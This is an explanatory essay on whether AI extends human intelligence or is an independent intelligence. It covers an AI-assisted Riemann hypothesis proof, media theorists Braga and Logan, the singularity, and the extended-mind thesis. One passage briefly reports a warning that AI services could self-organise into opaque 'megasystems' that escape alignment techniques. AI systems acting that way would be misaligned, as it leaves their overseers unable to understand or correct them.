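# Whether artificial intelligence extends human intelligence or is independent of it

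## What the question asks

People have argued since the first electronic computers about how to describe a machine that does intellectual work. Some see computers, including artificial intelligence (AI), as tools or media that extend human thinking, and believe any intelligence in the output belongs to the people who build and use them. Others believe a machine can be intelligent in its own right, and can grow more capable, without emotion, selfhood or the other attributes that accompany intelligence in people. The two camps often describe the same event differently, as with a mathematical proof from late 2026.

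### One proof, two descriptions

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He posted a four-page note instead of a paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the community around Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof a day later.

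Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. That proof needs a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

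One can tell this as the story of a mathematician and his instrument. Alpöge picked the problem. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* in Hindustan Times recounts that, after graduating in 2014, he told an interviewer his dream was to solve it. He also picked the route. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that appears in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* on the blog Off the Kuff. The groups that certified the proof congratulated Alpöge rather than Claude.

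The same facts can also be read as an account of the machine's own work. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The machine-generated draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. The user of an instrument can usually explain what it did at the decisive point. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) goes further and expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours.

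Strogatz and Yates could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whose work it was, because one gives more weight to who directed it and the other to who made the most progress.

### What sort of machine Claude is

Claude is a large language model, a type of neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers have the network predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, and a procedure adjusts the numbers after each prediction to make later ones slightly better. Further training enables the model to answer questions and carry out instructions.

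Some of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The system makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check an answer without human help.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Agents can also hand work to other agents. Some months before Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function satisfy the hypothesis,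 and Anthropic reports that Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate agents, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going".

### Four senses of independence

Whether Claude worked independently in that attempt depends on which of four things the word covers.

Independence in operation means doing a task without human help along the way. Claude had almost complete independence of this kind. OpenAI claims the same on a larger scale for the results it released in October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced 372 results on open problems and that, by OpenAI's account, almost all of them came from a single agent with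 a single prompt. Such independence alone proves little about intelligence, since a dishwasher also finishes its job without help.

An ability is independent in origin if the system gained it without learning from human examples or writings. Claude has little of this independence. Anthropic itself says that the improved bound drew on decades of research by mathematicians, and in Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes the same point about Alpöge's proof. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, comes much closer. Its developers gave it the rules of chess and Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself.

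Whether an AI's result is new and whether it derives from human work are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. One of OpenAI's October results was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that its proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but had never put together, so the result was new even though its materials were human. AlphaZero is the reverse case. It had no human games to learn from, yet it arrived at chess openings that people had played for centuries.

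A system has independence in kind if it is intelligent without the attributes that accompany intelligence in humans, such as a sense of self, emotion, curiosity, values or humour. AlphaZero plays far better than any person and, as far as anyone knows, neither wants to win nor minds losing. Its playing strength establishes capability, meaning measured success at a task, but both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether AlphaZero is intelligent. By contrast, a complete simulation of a human brain, if anyone ever built one, would have intelligence of the human kind, even if it ran unaided for years and had many desires.

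Independence in aims means pursuing ends that no person set. AlphaZero lacks it because its developers set winning as the goal. A system can also produce a surprising result without it. In November 2026 OpenAI published a long machine-generated paper on the speed of matrix multiplication. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one intermediate step appeared to solve a separate problem about the size of logic circuits, which had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* cautions that nobody has yet confirmed the step. Even if the step is correct, the model reached it while working toward a different result, so it does not show that the model set its own aim. A toddler who wants a toy on a high shelf but has to wait for an adult has an independent aim without independence in operation.

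An extension is a technology that enlarges what a person can do or think while the person supplies the purpose and the meaning. Of the four senses of independence, only independence in aims directly contradicts this definition. AlphaZero is highly independent in origin, but it still extends the thinking of chess professionals, who study its games to improve their own play. Claude's work on the zeta function also fits the definition, because people chose the problem and two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied and validated the paper.

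Alpöge's proof is a harder case because it is less clear how much of the meaning people supplied. Alpöge supplied the purpose, but he says he still has to learn parts of the proof, and Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand it. People did supply some of the meaning, because Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of a file, but a person has to judge whether that claim is the Riemann hypothesis. This is a smaller share than mathematicians are used to, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is enough to call the proof an extension of human intelligence.

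### Two research programmes

The disagreement is nearly as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funds for ten people to work together for two months at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' speed or memory. In their plan, people work with the machine only as its programmers. The goal was a machine that did the thinking, though the word "simulate" leaves open whether such a machine would have intelligence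 or only reproduce its effects.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, finding the answer took seconds. He therefore proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers do the routine work in between.

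Licklider explicitly distinguished his idea of a partnership between people and computers from "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer. In an extended-man system, the operator supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. Licklider's model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that need each other. He did not think the partnership would last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be ten or five hundred.

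Some mathematicians now speak of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone, and they see Alpöge's proof as a preview of it. This is close to Licklider's picture, but the division of labour has shifted. Alpöge set the goal and supplied the leading idea, while a proof checker did most of the work of evaluating the argument, which Licklider had reserved for people.

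Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the fullest early account of the computer as an extension of human intelligence. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Its leading example is an architect at a large screen who tries out a building on a hillside while a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", redraws the view, looks up catalogue data and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings. Engelbart also counted language, methods of work and training as aids. These had long increased people's abilities, and he remarked that in this sense the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries".

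Engelbart also held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, rather than to the machine or the unaided person. The system consists of a person and the language, artefacts and methods that person has trained in. He accepted that some of its processes run in the artefact without human intervention, so on his account a computer can run some processes independently and still be an extension of human intelligence.

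This answer is attractive for Alpöge's proof because it avoids having to choose between crediting the person and crediting the AI. It looks weaker for a result that came from one prompt. The person is still part of the system, but the account doesn't specify how small the human share can become before "augmented human" stops being a useful description.

### What "singularity" means

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a computing pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology, which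 seemed to be leading to some essential singularity in history beyond which human life could not continue as we know it. As Ulam reported it, the conversation was about technology in general, not intelligent machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in the 1980s and developed the idea in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045.

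Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil thought that superhuman intelligence had to be a machine separate from people. Vinge listed close links between humans and computers among the possible routes to it, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology. The idea of a singularity through extension is therefore at least coherent, and showing that computers extend human intelligence would not rule one out.

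### The special issue of *Information*

The two sides met directly in the open-access journal *Information*. Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto who had worked with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and Adriana Braga, a communication scholar in Rio de Janeiro, edited a special issue on the singularity that ran from 2017 to 2019. Their lead article, *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, argues that computers will never be smarter than their makers, because human intelligence depends on much more than logic and computation. In their call for papers, *AI and the Singularity*, they invited articles for and against the idea and warned that the lead article was "quite critical" of it.

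They used "singularity" more loosely than Vinge had, to mean the idea that computers can exceed human intelligence, with no mention of runaway improvement. The difference matters when reading the replies, because a person can believe that machines will overtake people at most intellectual tasks and still doubt that runaway improvement will follow.

Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted the whole issue as a book, *AI and the Singularity*, with an editorial and eighteen articles, four of which Logan wrote or co-wrote. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued that the singularity may be near. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, wrote that AI had hit a "barrier of meaning". Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote two papers on misinformation and political uses of doubt about superintelligence. Andrey Miroshnichenko asked whether robots would replace journalists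 and answered "Yes" in his title. Brett Lunceford wrote on love and emotion. Hugh Trenchard proposed a new test for machines, namely whether robots would get bored and invent team sports.

In the preface, the editors conceded that no conclusion was possible yet and that the collection held more wishful thinking and imagination than trustworthy data. Their February 2019 editorial was less cautious, concluding that AI "will never entirely replace human intelligence". They based this on one episode at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, where software overlooked a signal from two merging neutron stars and a researcher, Reed Essick, found it by going through the data himself. The episode is a good reason to keep a person checking that software, but it is weak evidence for a claim about what AI will never do. All the articles also predate the public release of chatbots built on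 large language models.

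## The case that a computer is a medium and not an intelligence

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) draw on two theorists to argue that AI is "a medium that extends human intelligence not a form of intelligence itself". The media theorist Marshall McLuhan held that technologies extend the people who use them. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon held that something has information in the full sense only if it has a self to which the information matters.

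### Extensions, figures and grounds

McLuhan called any technology that extends a human faculty a medium, so an abacus and an alphabet are media, just as a radio is. His slogan "the medium is the message" means that a medium changes its users whatever content it carries. Logan (2023), in *The Evolutionary Chain of Eight Forms of Language*, quotes a passage from *Understanding Media* (1964) in which McLuhan attributes this change to the "new scale" that each extension brings into people's affairs. The telephone, for example, let families and companies spread across continents, whatever callers talked about.

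McLuhan also distinguished a figure, the thing someone attends to, from its ground, the surroundings that give it meaning. Braga and Logan give the example of smoke from a factory chimney. People once took it as a sign of progress, but the ground has changed, and they now take the same smoke as a sign of pollution.

Braga and Logan accuse supporters of the singularity of looking at the computer as a figure without a ground. McLuhan remarked that logic is "figure without ground", and they regard a computer as nothing more than a logic device. It works on a problem as stated, with no understanding of where the problem came from or why it matters. A route planner, for instance, finds the quickest way to a hospital without understanding why the driver is in a hurry.

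The argument so far doesn't rule out an intelligent computer. A research assistant also extends a professor's abilities and changes how the professor works, yet is plainly intelligent. To conclude that a computer is a medium and not an intelligence, Braga and Logan need a reason to think that it has no ground of its own, and they rely on Deacon for one.

### From no self to no wisdom

In his book *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon defines information as "about something for something toward some end". A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is about a child's temperature, for the parent holding the thermometer, and toward a decision about calling a doctor. Engineers use a different measure, devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, that leaves out all three. It depends only on how far a signal narrows the possibilities, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether the toss decides a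 kick-off or an execution. Braga and Logan think a computer has only Shannon's kind of information, because "no one is home" to whom the information could mean anything.

The rest of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a thing with a sense of self can have purposes, since otherwise there is nobody whose purposes they could be.
2. Living things have purposes because they try to stay alive and reproduce. A computer has no self and no will to live, and it does what its makers and users tell it to do.
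3. A computer feels no pleasure or pain and has none of the brain chemistry that goes with them, so it has no emotions.
4. Curiosity is partly an emotion, an anticipation of reward, so a computer cannot be curious.
5. Values depend on purposes, so any values in a computer are its programmers' values.
6. Wisdom is the ability to choose objectives that fit one's values, and people acquire it through experience that is partly emotional. A computer therefore has no wisdom.
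7. All these attributes are essential to intelligence, so a computer cannot match human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

The biology in step 2 is more persuasive than it may look. Braga and Logan point out that when food runs short, bacteria communicate and form a slime in which they can migrate to find more. A bacterium therefore has something at stake, at least in a minimal sense, whereas a laptop's low-battery warning serves the user.

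They support the importance of emotion by citing the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who found that emotion takes part in ordinary reasoning. They also cite the psychologist Abigail Marsh's description of a patient who lost his emotions and could no longer make decisions after damage to part of his prefrontal cortex, although the areas that held his knowledge were spared. This is good evidence about people but much weaker evidence about machines, since a chess program chooses its moves without any emotion that anyone has detected.

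From step 5 they wrongly conclude that an artificial general intelligence (by which they mean a machine that its supporters expect to match or exceed human intelligence) cannot make better decisions than people do, because people supply its values. They make the same claim about curiosity. But a machine can pursue an aim more skillfully than the people who gave it that aim. The programmers of a chess computer, for example, gave it their own aim of winning, and it finds moves that they would never have found.

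### Abacuses, rules and intuition

Before computers, people calculated with abacuses and slide rules, and Braga and Logan observe that no one ever suggested these tools could think. They argue that a computer likewise only carries out operations that people ask for. Like a slide rule, a computer does not decide what to calculate, but the comparison is weaker for the operations themselves. A trader with an abacus moves every bead and can explain each move, whereas Alpöge asked Claude for help with a proof without asking for the particular steps it took, and he is still learning some of them.

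Braga and Logan argue that a computer's operations can't amount to thought, and they draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in a 1965 RAND Corporation report. Dreyfus separated knowing-that, which a person can put into symbols ("Paris is the capital of France"), from knowing-how, which is intuitive, like recognising a face. He believed that human expertise consists mostly of knowing-how, that it depends on context, and that nobody could capture it in rules for a computer to follow. Braga and Logan see a parallel with McLuhan's ground, because McLuhan also thought that the ground operates below the level of awareness.

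Dreyfus criticised programs that stored knowledge as explicit rules, and he was largely right about them. Neural networks instead learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, and recognising faces is the skill Braga and Logan use to illustrate knowing-how. The title of Logan and Marlie Tandoc's 2018 article for the special issue draws a related contrast between "the Pattern of Human Thought" and "AI Data Processing". Neural networks make that contrast harder to draw too, because they process data by finding patterns in it.

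Braga and Logan also hold that computers work in closed systems, where the rules are fixed, while science and art are open and advance by breaking rules. For this reason they discount AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go (they credit it to OpenAI, though DeepMind built it). Their best example of the difference is the number zero. The Greek philosopher Parmenides argued that non-being cannot be, and they believe this logic is why the Greeks, despite their geometry, never came up with zero. Indian mathematicians were more practical. When they recorded an abacus count such as 302, they wrote a mark that meant "leave a space" for the empty column, and place-value numbers, negative numbers and algebra developed from that practice.

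If the story is right, it shows that a bad premise can hold people back for centuries. It shows little about the limits of logic, because arithmetic is as logical with zero as without it. The Indian mathematicians, like Einstein, dropped an assumption but kept the rules of inference. Braga and Logan even claim that logic cannot generate new knowledge and can only restate what people already know. I doubt many mathematicians would agree, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then add nothing, since it follows from axioms they accepted long ago.

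### Narcissus and the network

In McLuhan's reading of the Greek myth, Narcissus mistakes his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself. He becomes so fascinated by this extension of himself that he turns into its servomechanism, a device that adjusts itself to follow a signal. Braga and Logan think some supporters of machine intelligence likewise see their own logical side in the computer and fall in love with it. They also compare the hope of uploading one's mind to a computer with the Christian hope of eternal life.

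This explanation is about people and leaves open whether they are right about machines. It could equally be applied to scholars of media, who have their own reasons to find the singularity unwelcome. Braga and Logan all but invite this reply by reporting that they "immediately sensed that it was wrong" when they first heard of the singularity, and by attributing the disagreement to the two sides' different emotional needs.

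The myth works better as a warning to users. McLuhan thought people serve their technologies by constantly adapting to them. Braga and Logan give the example of the car, saying that total dependence on it has helped warm the climate. They also quote the physicist Haim Harari, who worried less about thinking machines than about "a world led by people who think like machines". A doctor who stops questioning a program's diagnoses will lose the habit of judgement, whether or not the program is intelligent.

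Braga and Logan take their hopes for computers from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who proposes treating the computer as the ground instead of the figure. On this view, intelligence will grow among people connected by computers, much as it grew when universities, cities and the printing press brought thinkers into contact. Their example is their own field, which once had a Toronto school and a New York school, named after the cities where their members lived, and now has a Media Ecology School with members all over the world.

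This evidence is modest. It shows that distance matters less to scholars than it used to, but not that they think better. Rushkoff's idea also doesn't restrict the network to people. In lectures in Lisbon, the philosopher Schneider (2024) argued that many humans are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She also warned that separate AI services might organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual techniques for aligning AI with human aims.

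### Whether a computer could be conscious

Logan's *Can Computers Become Conscious* (2017), also in the special issue, starts from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as tasting something or being in pain. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Logan immediately dismisses phenomenal consciousness in computers because they have no nervous system and no integrated set of sense organs.

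Access consciousness, he argues, consists of listening to one's own inner speech. Inner speech requires outer speech, which requires a desire to communicate, which requires emotions, which require a living body. A computer has no living body, so it has no language and no inner speech to listen to.

Large language models are a counterexample to the middle step of this argument. They use language fluently, but they learned it from text rather than from a desire to communicate. Logan could fairly reply that living people developed that language. But his conclusion also requires that a machine without emotions cannot have words to reason with, and current models write out intermediate steps that help them reach an answer. This comes fairly close to what Block meant by access consciousness.

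Whether the model experiences anything is a separate question, and Logan's doubts about it are as reasonable now as they were in 2017. His own criterion for consciousness makes them a little awkward to defend, though. In a 2019 article he attributed a primitive form of phenomenal consciousness to bacteria because they can tell food from toxins and move accordingly. A robot with chemical sensors could do the same, so he could exclude it only on the ground that it isn't alive. Logan was careful to call his conclusion a belief, because people had once "proved" heavier-than-air flight impossible.

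### What Logan has written since ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Logan based his argument mainly on one attribute of intelligence, the ability to formulate problems. *Can AI Ever Control us Humans* (Logan, 2023) considers a list of 71 definitions of intelligence, most of which mention solving problems, adapting to one's environment or achieving goals. He thinks they leave out formulating problems, which he considers one of the most important elements. By this test, AI ranks below any plant or bacterium, because every organism has problems of its own, beginning with staying alive.

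He concludes that AI could never take control of people, because nothing would make it want to, although people with evil intentions could use it to do harm. He also thinks the idea of the singularity fails for the same reason, since a computer could not conceive the goal of programming a smarter computer. But a person could give it that goal.

Still, this is a better argument than the long list of attributes. Good questions are rare, and Braga and Logan quote Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. But people and machines formulate problems at many levels. Logan is right about the top-level question, since people gave Claude the Riemann hypothesis to work on, but he is wrong about the smaller ones, because Claude posed a great many of those for itself and its subordinate agents.

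Logan (2024), in *What is AI?*, calls AI "merely a tool" and compares it to an electronic encyclopedia that also automates the search for relevant information. He maintains that the intelligence belongs to the people who build and use the tool. The encyclopedia comparison doesn't fit Claude's improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function well, because no document contained the improvement. Logan could still attribute the intelligence behind that result to Claude's developers, but they had not known how to reach it.

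Logan has varied in how broadly he applies the term "artificial intelligence". In 2023 he argued that writing and numerals are forms of it, because they help people solve problems and have no agenda of their own. A year later he asked whether they are and answered "I think not". Under either usage, he places AI in a line of descent from the alphabet. *The Evolutionary Chain of Eight Forms of Language* makes AI the eighth "language", after speech, writing, mathematics, science, computing, the Internet and search engines. Granata (2024), in *A chatbot for a thought*, similarly compares language models, which outsource the making of language, to the phonetic alphabet, which abstracted thought. In the title of his 2025 essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring about an Intellectual Revolution*, Logan also asks whether the revolution will be as profound as the Enlightenment, which one could ask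 of a medium as easily as of an intelligence.

Many people outside media theory also view AI as a tool. Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, reports that Pope Leo XIV called it "above all else a tool". But "merely a tool" is an odd phrase for a follower of McLuhan. If a medium changes its users however they use it, then good intentions are not enough to make it safe, and Logan's claim that technologies have no agenda is less reassuring than he suggests. Kushner, who also works from McLuhan, treats AI as a new communicative environment rather than merely a tool, which seems closer to McLuhan's theory.

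### Ranking apples and oranges

Braga and Logan admit that they chose their list of attributes subjectively and may be defining a "humane form of intelligence", as one reviewer suggested. They write that human and machine intelligence differ so completely that calling one greater than the other is like comparing apples and oranges. Yet in the same article they insist that machine intelligence can never exceed human intelligence. Braga and Logan (2021) repeat both that conclusion and the list in *The Singularity Hoax*.

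If nobody can rank the two kinds of intelligence, then the claim that machines cannot exceed us makes no more sense than the claim that they will.

One could defend the claim by defining intelligence to include emotion and humour, so that nothing lacking them can be more intelligent than a person. The claim would then be true, but we would learn nothing from it about the future. A machine without emotion or humour could solve every open problem in mathematics and run a large company, and it would still not count as more intelligent than a person.

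One could also read the claim as a prediction that machines without these attributes will fail at tasks that people manage. This reading is more interesting because evidence can count for or against the prediction. But a subjectively chosen list of attributes can't support it. Supporting it would require evidence, for each attribute, that lacking it affects results.

Besides, people often compare apples and oranges by weight or price. Braga and Logan make the same sort of comparison when they grant that computers outperform people at logic and computation. They can still claim that a machine's abilities differ in kind from human intelligence and do not add up to it. Many supporters of AI would readily accept that, but they deny that a machine needs human attributes to be intelligent. Pei Wang and two colleagues took up this question in their reply in the special issue.

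### The argument without the logic device

Much of the 2017 article depends on treating computers as step-by-step logic devices. Braga and Logan write that a computer deals with "one bit of data at a time" while human thought is simultaneous, and they conclude from this that a computer lacks intuition, imagination and a grasp of context. They even argue that it is incapable of metaphor because its circuits represent only true and false.

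This describes at most the hardware of a neural network. The chips do arithmetic on zeros and ones, but the network's adjustable numbers act together, and no single one represents a rule. Braga and Logan themselves call the human mind emergent, meaning that it has properties its parts lack; for example, it can understand metaphors, though no single neuron can. They give no good reason why emergence should be possible in brains but not in software.

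Deacon's part of the argument doesn't depend on how computers work, and one can restate it for language models. Information in the full sense has to matter to someone. Nothing matters to a language model, because it has no body to keep alive and loses nothing by being wrong. Its output has meaning only because people wrote the training text about things that mattered to them, and because other people read the output for their own purposes. The model is therefore a medium that carries meaning between people, as a book does.

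Opponents will probably attack the premise that nothing matters to the model. Braga and Logan wrote that "there is no reward for a computer", which is false in a technical sense because reinforcement learning works by reward. Anything that corrects its errors to reach a goal, even a thermostat, has a purpose in an engineer's sense. Deacon also requires that the goal matter to the system itself.

Natural selection supplied the most basic human goals, so the fact that people supplied a machine's goals doesn't settle much. A more important difference is that a machine's goals generally serve somebody else, while an organism's goals serve the organism. The central question is whether a system needs a purpose of its own to count as intelligent.

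The restated argument establishes no limit on what a model can do unless someone also shows that a particular task requires a solver who cares about the outcome. A person could accept every step and still expect machines to overtake people at mathematics. The restatement therefore supports Braga and Logan's claim that a computer is a medium, but not their claim that there is a ceiling on what it can do.

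### A humane idea of intelligence

Braga and Logan's best defence is their reason for writing. They feared that supporters of the singularity would persuade people to lower the threshold for human intelligence until machines could meet it, which would devalue imagination, aesthetics, altruism, creativity and wisdom. "Engineers should not be defining intelligence," they write, and they cite the word "information" as a precedent. Shannon's measure was useful for sending signals, but in their view engineers caused confusion by calling it information.

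This worry doesn't depend on any forecast. If a school starts to treat intelligence as whatever a standard test measures, partly because software can take the same test, teachers will gradually teach to the test, and a pupil's judgement, humour and concern for others will count for less. This could happen even if the software did badly. If it did better than every pupil, the pressure might well be worse, because the part of intelligence that tests measure would start to look like the whole.

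On this reading, the article is a recommendation about what to value, and the list's subjectivity is not a problem because people are entitled to choose what they value. The claim of impossibility adds nothing to the recommendation and may weaken it, because anyone who bases the worth of human imagination on what machines fail to do will have to reconsider each time a machine succeeds.

Logan has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 he wrote that to suggest AI is a form of intelligence is "to demean human intelligence". It is hard to see why, since people call dogs and crows intelligent without thinking less of themselves.

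## The case that AI can become part of a person's mind

Braga and Logan hold that a computer extends a mind from the outside, much as a telescope extends an eye. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a tool can be a literal part of its user's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for this claim. If it is right, some of the work an AI does may be its user's own thinking, in which case the AI would be neither a mere tool nor a separate intelligence.

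### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Players of the video game Tetris fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place.

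Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle: if something in the world does a job we would readily call cognitive in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

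Clark and Chalmers argue that processes such as working out whether a shape fits can take place partly outside the head. To show that beliefs can also lie outside the head, they compare two imaginary people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if an otherwise identical Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have a different belief even though his brain was the same.

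They don't claim that every reference book is part of its reader's mind. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- **Constant availability:** the notebook is always with him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust:** he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

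Clark and Chalmers considered past endorsement a debatable condition, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless its user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", which few people were in 1998.

### An assistant that remembers its user

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) describes an add-on that turns Anthropic's programming agent into a personal assistant with a lasting memory. It keeps the user's decisions and preferences in text files, connects to services such as email, and can wait for instructions or act without being asked. Suppose Maya has used an assistant like this for a year. She once told it that her sister is allergic to walnuts, but has since forgotten about the allergy. When she asks it to plan a birthday dinner, it reminds her of the allergy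 and proposes a menu.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Maya's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Met | Met if she routinely consults it, but not if she often acts without it |
| Easy access | Met | Met while she has a connection and an account |
| Automatic trust | Met | Likely for facts she supplied, but unwise for much of the rest |
| Past endorsement | Met, since he wrote the entries | Met for what she told it, but not for what it inferred from her email or learned in training |

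The note about the walnut allergy fits all four conditions well. If Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, then Maya probably still believes that her sister is allergic to walnuts. The recipes are different, because they come from the language model and Maya has never seen them before. Her assistant's memory file could therefore be part of her mind even if the model that reads it is not.

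Otto reads his own words, while Maya gets a new sentence that the model has composed, perhaps with a mistake in it. This difference is probably not decisive, because human memory also reconstructs events instead of replaying them.

Automatic trust is the hardest condition for an AI to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies it as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, and concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". It prefers the idea of an "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require automatic trust. Dropping that requirement makes the theory safer to apply but weaker, because patients also consult doctors and weigh their advice, and nobody thinks the doctor becomes part of the patient's mind.

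### Clark on generative AI, and System 0

Clark applied the thesis to current systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that ensure that handing over some of their thinking improves their own thinking instead of degrading it.

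This is good advice, but it fits awkwardly with automatic trust, since Otto doesn't practise such hygiene with his notebook. The best reply is that people don't trust their own memories unconditionally either. A teacher who knows she is bad at names checks the class list, but her memory for names is still part of her mind. It may be enough that a person has learned where to trust an AI and where not to.

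*The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. It proposes that the AI systems around a person form a third layer, System 0, a "preprocessor" that shapes what reaches the other two. A later paper by the same group, *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results before anyone has looked at them.

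AI clearly filters what people see, but it is less clear whether this makes it part of their minds, since a newspaper editor also decides what readers find on the front page. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues answer that a newspaper gives everyone the same material, whereas System 0 and each user adapt to each other. They also give up strict parity and, following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, treat integration as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as trust, reliability, durability and how well the tool fits the individual.

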